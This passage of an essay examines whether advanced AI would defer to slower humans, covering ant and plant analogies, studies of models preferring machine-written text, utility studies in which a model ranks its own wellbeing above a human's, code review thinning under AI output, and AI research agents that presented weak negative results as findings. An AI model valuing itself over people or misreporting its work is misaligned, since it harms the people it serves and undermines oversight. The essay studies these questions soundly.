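Lovelock's plants, like the trees that people value, are slow but not useless. Their p is slightly above zero, since a gardener who sees a wilting leaf knows to fetch water.

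The analogy fails to reassure, because an AI could need a living Earth without needing humanity. Forests and ocean algae help regulate the climate and would do so without people, who are currently warming the planet. Our need for plants hasn't stopped us from clearing forests or wiping out individual species. An AI's need for a living Earth could also end, just as Butler allowed that machines might stop depending on people. An AI that could cool the planet artificially, or do its computing elsewhere, would have less reason to care about the biosphere.

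In another way, the analogy is too gloomy. Unlike plants, people can explain what they want, and they design AI and own the power stations it runs on, at least for now.

### Conitzer's ants

Lovelock's comparison is about speed, so it bears mainly on d. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* is about understanding, which bears on p. Conitzer supposes that ants had somehow made humans serve them, according to the ants' own idea of service, and describes the results in seven imaginary memoirs by the humans. The humans stand for a superintelligent AI and the ants for us.

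In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters. They do nothing else, so they never develop a theory of disease, and an infection destroys colonies while the humans watch. In the second, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on vast farms to have more to kill. The ants can't object because they can't form the idea of an anteater farm.

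In the next three memoirs, the humans are freer to learn. They work out that a fungus is killing the ants, but in each memoir a different rule stops them from making full use of this knowledge. One group keeps to the jobs it has always done. Another may only pass on information, but ants can't understand an explanation of infectious disease. A third may take only actions that ants would recognise, so it steers infected ants away from the nest but can't develop an antifungal. In the sixth memoir, humans spread across the galaxy to protect the ants, who can never leave Earth because the humans treat the ant hill as sacred.

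The seventh memoir is the most relevant to whether an AI would consult people. In it, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. One of its projects sends ants off at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop at a faster pace. The council gave up asking the ants about such things long ago.

These humans have organised a civilisation around the ants' welfare, and they feel neither boredom nor contempt towards them. They stopped consulting the ants because ants have no views about relativistic travel, and wouldn't have any if they were faster. So an AI could be completely devoted to people and still leave them out of its decisions. Conitzer also doubts that the council's question has an answer, since an ant that could understand the options would no longer be the same creature. If the council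 chose to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own theory of what is good for ants.

This argument is stronger than the one from speed, but it depends on how closely the gap between ants and humans resembles the gap between humans and a superintelligence. Conitzer acknowledges that ants and humans both evolved, whereas people are making AI. Language is a more important difference, because humans can learn new concepts, ask for explanations and notice when an explanation doesn't make sense. If people could understand an AI's discoveries after enough study, they could still contribute to its decisions. Conitzer isn't confident that people could understand them, and points out that quantum physics is still hard to grasp intuitively after a century. But the example also supports the opposite view, because people who find quantum physics baffling have still used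 it to build lasers and computer chips.

He also describes future systems for which the ant comparison would be wrong. One is an AI that far exceeds people in some respects, such as speed or engineering, but understands the world less well in others. People would keep a substantial p wherever the AI was weak. Another is a vastly intelligent AI with no access to what being human is like. It would have reason to ask people about their experience, however slowly they replied.

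Values are a harder case. If there are facts about right and wrong that anyone intelligent enough can discover, a superintelligence might need no human advice even about ethics. If there are no such facts, better reasoning can't replace what people want, and Conitzer thinks we should be less comfortable leaving decisions to the AI.

Conitzer assumes "no cyborgs and no biohacking", so his ants never get better brains. His argument applies to unaugmented humans and leaves open whether a merger could close the gap.

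### A taste for machine-written text

None of this shows how existing systems treat people. The experiment most often cited as evidence of bias against humans is in *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote competing descriptions. Each model then had to recommend one item from each pair without being told who had written which description.

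The team tried to make the comparison fair. For products, the writing model received a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description, but not the description itself. For papers, it received the text without the abstract, along with a target length, because the models' abstracts were otherwise two to three times as long as the human ones. The film summaries are less well matched because the model received only the title and year, so its summary could differ from the human one in content as well as style.

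Machine-written text might simply be better, so the team also asked 13 research assistants to choose, six for each kind of item. The table shows how often people and models picked the item with the machine-written description.

| Item and writer | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
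| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products, much smaller for papers and films, and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The study used so few human judges that the smaller gaps could easily change in a larger test, and Laurito and colleagues call their human comparison preliminary.

Some models also favoured whichever description came first. GPT-4 chose the first film summary 73 per cent of the time. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this bias from favouring either writer, but it pulls the results towards 50 per cent. If a model took the first item 80 per cent of the time regardless of who wrote it, and otherwise chose the machine's text nine times out of ten, it would choose the machine's text only 58 per cent of the time overall. The true preference may therefore be stronger than some of the reported figures.

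The team interpreted the results as potential discrimination against humans as a class. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that the prompts never identified the writer, and that the models might be responding to familiar features of style or to real differences in polish between professional-sounding text and amateur work. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that professionals often write product descriptions and that academics write their abstracts carefully. They accepted that the results could reflect a halo effect, in which a description written in a typical AI style makes the product seem better, but argued that the harm is the same for a person who loses a sale because of it.

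A re-analysis supports the style interpretation. Because the same five models both wrote and judged the texts, the data can show whether each one favours its own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) examined nearly 22,000 recorded choices, adjusting for how much all the models liked each model's text and how much each judge liked machine text in general. After these adjustments, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95 per cent interval −0.8 to 4.6), so the true difference could be zero. All five models liked GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them between 77 and 95 per cent of the time. This pattern fits a shared taste and gives little support to the idea that models recognise and favour their own writing.

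Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest. The calculations use the original team's public data, so they are easy to check, but they aren't a replication and don't cover models released after 2024. Repeating the study with current models and several hundred human judges would be cheap, but no one seems to have done it.

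The shared taste may come from a preference for predictable text. In a study that Żatuchin reviews, Wataoka and colleagues found that models acting as judges give higher marks to text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. If that explains the product results, human writers lose out partly because their prose is less predictable, and so carries more bits per word. Their typing speed doesn't affect the result, because a judging model receives only the finished text.

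Models tend to favour a passage when they are told a human wrote it. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), they chose between literary passages by humans and by AI. Without labels, they picked the AI passage 49.7 per cent of the time, which shows no preference. With accurate labels the figure fell to 39.6 per cent, and with swapped labels it rose to 62.7 per cent. A model that held people in contempt should have favoured the passages labelled as AI-written. The unlabelled result also shows that the preference for machine prose doesn't extend to every kind of writing.

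Labels saying who wrote a text may soon be unnecessary, because *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the most advanced models can tell from a single text whether a human or an AI wrote it. A model that can do this might apply its respect for human authors, its preference for AI prose, or both, and the existing experiments don't show which would have the stronger effect.

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found a bias that is easy to confuse with these. When they changed only a job's title to one related to AI, models raised their salary estimates by about 10 per cent. Here the models overvalue AI as a subject, and the beneficiary is a human with an AI-related job title.

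A preference for style is less alarming than a low opinion of people, because a seller can get around it by having a chatbot rewrite the advertisement. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of doing this a "gate tax". It would fall hardest on people who can't afford the best models or don't know they need them, and even sellers whose original descriptions were good would have to pay to make up for a fault in someone else's AI.

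### Weighing people against AIs

Another line of research asks models directly what they would prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500 and made them choose A or B. From many such choices the team estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes the model chooses more often. Each utility has an average μ and a variance σ², because models don't always give the same answer. The probability of choosing x over y is then

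P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the function that turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are equal, the probability is one half. The formula fitted larger models better, and the largest ones seldom contradicted themselves by preferring x to y, y to z and z to x.

The team then calculated exchange rates. They fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln N + b

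to the utility of N units of something, such as N lives saved in a particular country, and found the quantities at which two curves had the same height. On this measure GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

That looks much more like a judgement of people than a taste in advertisements does. But some other results point the other way. Larger models tended to give low rankings to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force. Also, all the exchange rates come from answers to hypothetical questions.

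The exchange rates are also numerically sensitive. If two curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a), so a modest change in the utilities multiplies the rate. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested how much this matters by asking five other models similar questions during different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad ranking of outcomes stayed the same, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47, far more than when the researchers only reworded the question.

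A shift of that size would not reverse a ten-to-one preference, but it could reverse any preference weaker than about two and a half to one. Trhlik and colleagues found that context affected answers most in subjective decisions about harm, fairness between groups and self-preservation, the decisions that matter most here. A model that seems selfish when asked an A-or-B question without context may not act selfishly in its work.

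*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) comes closest to a replication. Zhou and Ackerman repeated the forced choices with seven newer models, using religions, animal species, countries and policies as the outcomes. The choices were again coherent, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

They then checked whether the models would work harder for what they had said they preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. If the preferences worked as motives, a model should have written better when it ranked the prize highly. Judges who couldn't see the prize favoured the work written for a highly ranked prize 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could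 do better, because when they were simply urged to make an effort, judges favoured the result 76.8 per cent of the time.

Zhou and Ackerman didn't test a model's regard for its own wellbeing, so that finding remains neither confirmed nor refuted. Their result does weaken the inference from it, because a model can rank people consistently in a questionnaire without the ranking affecting how well the model works. The ranking could still do harm if a model had to choose directly between people, since that choice is much more like the questionnaire than an essay competition is.

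### Bets on human experts

The evidence closest to the pL and cd calculation concerns whose predictions models rely on. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms when asked directly. When the same models saw how each had performed and had to choose one to make a prediction, they tended to pick the algorithm, even where the human had done better. Smaller models were more prone to this. The main results date from mid-2024.

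Those models underestimated p. They described people favorably but didn't rely on them when it would have helped. This habit matters more for the pessimistic answer than a preference in prose style does, because an AI that had it would leave out people whose advice was worth the wait. It is also easier to correct than contempt would be, since a developer can adjust an AI's estimates by comparing them with the human track record.

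None of these experiments made a model wait, so they don't test how it responds to slowness, which is the subject of the tree comparison. A direct test would let an agent choose between acting at once and asking a person, then vary the delay, the cost of each hour and the person's past accuracy. An agent that followed the formula would stop asking once cd exceeded pL. An agent would be holding slowness against people if it stopped asking them earlier than that but didn't do the same with an equally slow and equally accurate machine.

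## What happens to slow people in work shared with fast machines

An employer can decide that a person is too slow even if no AI does. When a machine does most of a job quickly, the steps left to people take up most of the time, so anyone who wants the job done sooner will look at those steps first.

### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors would speed up programs less than many engineers hoped, because some parts of a program have to run one after another. Amdahl's law also applies to a person and an AI doing one task together.

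Let h be the human share, the fraction of the task's original duration that goes on steps a person still does. A machine does everything else k times as fast as before. The whole task then speeds up by

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

If a person still does ten hours of a 40-hour job, h is 0.25. A machine 50 times as fast cuts the other 30 hours to 36 minutes, so the whole job takes 10.6 hours and is 3.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast machine would leave the person's ten hours, so the speedup can never exceed four. The table gives the speedup for other values.

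| Human share | Machine 10 times as fast | 50 times | 1,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.99 | 4 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 91 | 100 |
| None | 10 | 50 | 1,000 | None |

With a human share of 25 per cent, replacing the 50-fold machine with a 1,000-fold one speeds the job up by only about 6 per cent. Cutting the human share to 5 per cent nearly quadruples the speed. If the machine can also do the person's part 50 times as fast, removing the person finishes the job in 48 minutes. In general, removing the person makes the job faster by a further factor of

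hk + 1 − h.

With h at 0.25, that factor is 3.25 for a machine 10 times as fast, 13.25 for one 50 times as fast and about 251 for one 1,000 times as fast. The gain from removing the person grows as the machine gets faster, even though the person works as quickly and as well as before.

The formula describes one job whose steps follow each other. In a steady flow of jobs, a slow step can also create a growing backlog. Suppose programmers write 90 changes a week and their colleagues can check 100. If AI doubles the writing to 180, finished work rises from 90 to 100 changes a week, and the backlog grows by 80 every week. The company can move programmers to checking, check less carefully, or let a machine do the checking.

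Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worried about the same mismatch for a different reason. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned that people could lose effective control of a machine by acting too slowly. A car, for example, may hit a wall before its driver has time to see it and brake. People may keep the right to criticise what a machine does, but their criticism can arrive long after it would have helped. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines must keep pace with the machines' performance. His warning implies that if an employer shortens the human check to save time, as Amdahl's arithmetic gives it reason to do, the check can become too short for people to control the machine.

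### What happened to code review

The best evidence on both points comes from software companies, because they keep dated records of who wrote and who checked each change. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues can inspect before anyone merges it into the main program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI tools, and accounted for company-wide trends by using colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months as a comparison group.

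The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. The team's main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, a factor of 1.46, because it excludes anything that affected the whole company in a given month. Two other methods gave average effects of about 14 and 18 per cent from adopting the tools, but neither result was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. AI probably raised output, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

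The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

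The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. According to He and colleagues, the company kept up mainly by letting work bypass human review. The human share fell because people looked at less, even though there were more reviewers at the end than at the start.

It is unclear whether this did any harm. Programmers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the old reviewing was unnecessary. But these measures miss faults that take months to appear and code that becomes harder to understand. Conditions at the company were unusually favourable, with keen managers and no limit on spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues treat the gain in output as an upper bound on what other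 firms should expect.

Reviewers elsewhere describe similar pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which 77.8 per cent of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Many open-source projects respond by doing little or no checking. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

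Putting a machine at the slow step doesn't always reduce the workload of the people there. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer. Afterwards, the people maintaining those projects reviewed about 10 per cent more pull requests and 14 per cent more comments on each. Pull requests from people jumped in the first month, so part of the reason may be that contributors responded to the new reviewer by submitting more work.

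### From writing code to shipping it

Extra code can also get held up after review. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the estimated combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a small bundle of changes that a programmer saves together.

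| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks between writing code and releasing it. In their model, each stage combines human effort with the output of the stage before it, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between these two inputs. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is zero when a process needs the two in fixed proportions, and very large when either can fully replace the other.

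A single stage shows how restrictive 0.25 is. Let X be the code that arrives, H the human effort and Y the output, and give the two inputs equal weight, purely for illustration. An elasticity of 0.25 then means

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If code (X) and human effort (H) both start at 1, output (Y) also starts at 1. Doubling the code alone raises output by 21 per cent, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 per cent. With unlimited code, however, doubling human effort doubles output.

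Being the slow step can make people more valuable. When code is nearly free, a company's output depends almost entirely on the people who can decide what to do with it, so the company has good reason to pay them well. But their scarcity also makes it more profitable to build a machine that could replace them, so their high pay may not last long.

Customers are another bottleneck, and one that no employer can remove. Demirer and colleagues found a broad rise in the number of new products on four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions since mid-2025, but no rise in use of new products during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and we can't tell which from the data.

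### What people still contribute

Amdahl's law is a reason to remove the person only if the machine can do the person's part. If it can't, removing the person makes the work fail sooner. The best figures on this come from AI research, where the companies building the agents have a strong incentive to automate.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use AI agents. By mid-August 2026, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computation a day. Yet people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a very small part of what the agents wrote.

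An AI classifier produced the figures on success and intervention, and it left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The figures don't show whether each intervention was necessary, since a researcher may step in merely to save time. They also don't measure how long people spent intervening. If steering an eight-hour task takes five minutes, the human share is about 1 per cent and the maximum speedup is 96-fold. People would then hold the work up very little, unless the agent had to wait for them, for example while they slept.

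Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens without any steering. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, further credits for experiments, and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

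The agents did all the engineering without help. Their papers scored two and one out of six, and the study's authors rejected both. The agents proposed sensible ideas, similar to those of the original researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. In both cases they gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Their own reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds.

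Both agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model credits unspent, so a faster machine would not have done better. They lacked the judgement to recognise that an approach had failed and start again, so a person's answer had a high chance of changing what either agent should do next.

Two papers are a very small sample, and graders may mark a paper down if they know a machine wrote it and have already answered its question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software and found nearly all the same failures, so the failures are less likely to be specific to one model or its software. They plan to run more papers with newer models, and their current result could soon be out of date.

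Removing people too early will also be easier to notice in some jobs than in others. Anyone can see that a program has failed its tests, but it may take an expert to recognise that a plausible research paper is worthless, and a company that has stopped consulting experts would be slow to find out.

### Chess teams

For people who think a slow human can still improve a fast machine, the favourite example is chess. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both men could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month before. With the machines handling tactics for both players, Kasparov lost much of his usual advantage.

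In 2005 an online chess tournament admitted any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary PCs, ahead of grandmasters who had computers of their own. In The New York Review of Books in 2010, Garry Kasparov credited the amateurs' method, which was to question their programs skillfully and compare the answers.

This happened when programs were very strong but still had weaknesses that a practised person could spot. Many writers took it to mean that a person plus a machine beats either alone, but programs have since become far stronger than any human player, and somebody who overrules one today is much more likely to spoil a good move than to improve a bad one. Correspondence chess is the nearest thing to a continuing test of whether people still add anything, because it allows computers and gives players days to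 think. Nearly all its top-level games now end in draws, so players have little chance to show that they contributed.

### When a person improves a joint system

Experiments on other tasks had similar results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, addresses the same question for generative AI only, using almost entirely different studies. Both analyses measure effects by Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely scores vary).

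| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People generally do better with AI than without it, but the pair generally does worse than the stronger partner would alone. The 2026 figure for this second comparison is −0.35, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.52 to −0.18. It comes from 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone.

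The standard is demanding because it uses whichever partner turned out to score higher, which favours the one that had more luck. A manager would have to know in advance which partner was better. The averages also combine accuracy, speed and creative quality across very different tasks. AI agents carried out the 2026 review, from the search to the extraction of results, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

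The 2024 analysis found that combinations gained when the person was better than the AI and lost when the AI was better. This fits the history of chess, but it isn't obvious why a weaker partner should do harm instead of simply adding nothing. Suppose that an AI makes the decisions and a person overrules it in a fraction r of cases. In those cases the person is right with probability b and the AI would have been right with probability a. The change in overall accuracy is

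r × (b − a).

For example, a person might overrule the AI in 20 per cent of cases and be right in 60 per cent of those. If the AI would have been right in 80 per cent of them, overall accuracy falls by four percentage points. If the AI would have been right in only 40 per cent, accuracy rises by four points. The person's accuracy is the same in both examples, but in the second they choose better cases to overrule.

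A person can therefore help a machine that is more accurate overall if they can tell where it is weak. That gets harder as the machine's mistakes become rarer and less like human ones. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the person and the machine did different parts of the task. Dividing the work avoids much of the difficulty of spotting the machine's weaknesses because it removes the need to guess when one should overrule the other. Their finding is exploratory, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

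### The value of an hour's work

Even if machines become better than people at every task, including choosing when to intervene, economists have a standard reason to expect some work for people, called comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a task when it gives up less than the other party to do it, even if the other party does every task better.

If a machine can do an hour of a person's bookkeeping in 72 seconds and an hour of their gardening in six minutes, then in one hour it can do either 50 human hours' worth of bookkeeping or ten of gardening. The machine therefore gives up five hours' worth of bookkeeping for each hour's worth of gardening it does, while the person gives up only one. Both can gain if the person gardens and the machine does the bookkeeping.

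The gain from trade may be tiny. If a machine costs $1 an hour and does a bookkeeper's hour of work in 72 seconds, nobody will pay the bookkeeper more than 2 cents for that hour. The gardener's hour replaces six minutes of machine time, so it is worth at most 10 cents. Humans and machines would still trade, but human wages would be too low to cover today's rent.

The ceiling depends on the price of machine time, which could be much higher if computing power were scarce. If a machine could earn $1,000 an hour designing medicines, spending 72 seconds on an hour's worth of human bookkeeping would mean giving up $20, so a human bookkeeper could charge up to $20 an hour. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a similar argument about ants. A far superior being might still trade with ants, however small and weak, because its own time always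 has another use.

A high price for computing also encourages companies to build more of it. If supply grows enough to bring the price back to $1, the bookkeeper's ceiling falls back to 2 cents. Scarcity protects wages only as long as demand for computing stays ahead of supply.

### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out what this reasoning implies for a whole economy. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and he assumes that computing power grows without limit.

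In his model, people and computers can substitute for each other in any type of work, at a rate that depends on how much computing the work requires. If C is the computing needed to replace an hour of a person's most computation-heavy work, and A is the output that each unit of computing adds to the economy, the hourly wage W obeys

W ≤ A × C.

In the bookkeeping example, A is $1 per machine hour and C is 72 seconds. The wage equals the ceiling where computers and people do the same work, and is lower where only people do the work, because otherwise someone would have automated that work.

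Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't. His examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Hospitality, the arts and customer support may be supplementary. People can't remain the only ones doing bottleneck work for long, whatever their comparative advantage. Their output would stay roughly fixed while the rest of the economy grew, so its price would rise until automating the work became profitable. Some supplementary work could be left to people indefinitely.

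Computing then drives nearly all growth. Labour's share of income can be no larger than

human compute / (human compute + machine compute),

where human compute is the computing it would take to replace everyone's work. If machines have 99 times as much, labour's share is at most 1 per cent. Restrepo cites an estimate that the world's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴ operations per second, against 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain, which would reduce the share to practically nothing. Counting operations is a poor guide to thought, but the conclusion needs only that machine compute keeps growing while the human kind doesn't.

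Total wages in the model never fall below their level before AGI. Restrepo imagines workers who move to a zone without AGI and produce as they did before. They would earn their old wages there, so in an efficient economy their labour must be worth at least as much outside the zone.

This fits with the 2-cent wage because prices fall too. If a machine can do an hour of human work for 2 cents, a product that requires only that work also costs about 2 cents, so the bookkeeper can still buy it with an hour's wage.

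But housing and food also need land, energy and materials, which don't become cheap just because labour does. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument about wages fails if other scarce resources limit output, because workers in the AGI-free zone would have to compete for them. He replies that total income from wages and those resources would still rise, and that people own the resources. This doesn't show that a tenant with only labour to sell would gain as a landlord would.

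Replying to Restrepo in *Discussion* (2025), Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian also doubt that workers are sure to gain. Restrepo compares an economy with no automation to one with complete automation, but today's workers start in an economy that is already partly automated. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to change how income is divided, so that workers no longer earn what they contribute.

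The route to AGI also affects wages. They adjust gradually if companies know how to automate a job but lack the computing power. If computing power is plentiful, wages can drop suddenly when someone discovers how to automate the job. Until then, workers whose tasks nobody can automate may earn a large premium, as code reviewers might when the supply of code grows rapidly. Restrepo discloses that he has served on an economic advisory council at Anthropic since May 2025.

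The cost of automation may delay all of this. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already automate. It estimated that employing people would remain cheaper for decades in some of these tasks, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The study covers only computer vision, and cheaper general-purpose systems could shorten the delay.

### Jobs that need a human

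The ceiling on wages disappears where the buyer wants a person. Many people follow human chess champions, for example, although a phone can beat them. Thompson and colleagues argue that sports spectators likewise care about human struggle and achievement, so a machine that ran faster would not give them the same thing.

Restrepo thinks that enough computing could overcome most preferences of this kind. He asks who would insist on a human therapist if an AI one were always available, never got tired and matched the best in the world. He also asks whether parents would refuse a superior AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked the human touch. His examples are persuasive for services that people buy for their results, but less so for a friend's wedding speech, which people value because of who gives it.

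The amount of such work depends on what people with money choose to buy. If they always spent 5 per cent of their income on services only humans could provide, and the providers kept that money as pay, labour's share of income could not fall below about 5 per cent. That would be far better than Restrepo's limit of zero but much less than workers receive now, and their pay would depend on the tastes of whoever owned the machines.

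Law can reserve work for humans too. A country might require a human judge to pass sentence or a human doctor to sign a prescription, however well a machine could do either. Such a rule keeps a human in the job, but it less reliably ensures that the human judges each case. The silent approvals that He and colleagues counted show that a required signature can involve very little review when work arrives faster than anyone can read it. A lawmaker who wants real human decisions would have to limit the number of cases per person or require written reasons, and either would slow the work down again.

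Other laws push employers towards machines. Kulveit and colleagues note that human labour comes with minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes, while AI labour is subject to few equivalent rules. A minimum wage of $10 an hour would make it illegal to hire the bookkeeper whose work is worth 2 cents an hour for what that work is worth. Scrapping the minimum wage would make the job legal again, but it would pay too little to be worth taking.

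### When institutions stop needing people

People could lose influence as well as pay. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, through votes, boycotts and strikes, and partly because those institutions need human work to function. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there. Even brutal governments have needed soldiers, farmers and officials, and have tended to collapse when they failed to meet people's basic needs.

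Machines that replace human work would weaken people's influence as workers and as consumers. A strike has little effect if an employer can run more copies of an AI system. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US economic output and gives households a large influence over what companies produce, but most households get their money from wages. Firms and students might also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to acquire, which would make people less useful before machines could replace them.

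The decline might be hard to recognise because people could remain well off. Kulveit and colleagues describe a case where people live comfortably on investments or state payments while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. Output would rise and few people would be in need, but people would gradually lose the ability to direct the economy towards what they wanted.

People would presumably notice and object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that reinforces the decline but leaving out feedback that would slow it. He thinks they treat technology as the driving force and give too little weight to organised opposition and social conflict. People respond to what they expect from AI as well as to what it has already done, so political movements could form long before machines had replaced most workers.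 This makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but Jedlička expects that conflict over the approach of advanced AI could itself cause some of the most serious disruption.

Kulveit and colleagues considered resistance, but they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, so voters might find it harder to protect their economic position just when they most needed to. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Workers who organise while employers still depend on them can threaten to withhold their labour, but that threat weakens as machines take over more tasks.

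The same is true of attempts to share the gains. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. Either would give people an income that didn't depend on anyone needing their work. People who already owned part of the computing supply would also be in a stronger position than if they had to ask for payments after their labour had lost its value.

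## How brain–computer links work and how fast they are

Keeping up with AI through an implant would depend on devices that very few people have. Neuralink said in November 2026 that it had worked with "30+ participants", according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). All are patients in trials. Their implants carry information out of the brain so that someone who can't move or speak can control a computer, but very little information can yet be sent into the brain.

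### From an intention to a word

Suppose a woman with ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells that control movement) wants to tell a nurse, "I took the pill after breakfast." Her muscles no longer produce clear speech, but when she tries to say the words, neurons still fire in the part of her brain that controls her lips, tongue and jaw. A speech BCI uses this activity, not her opinions or memories.

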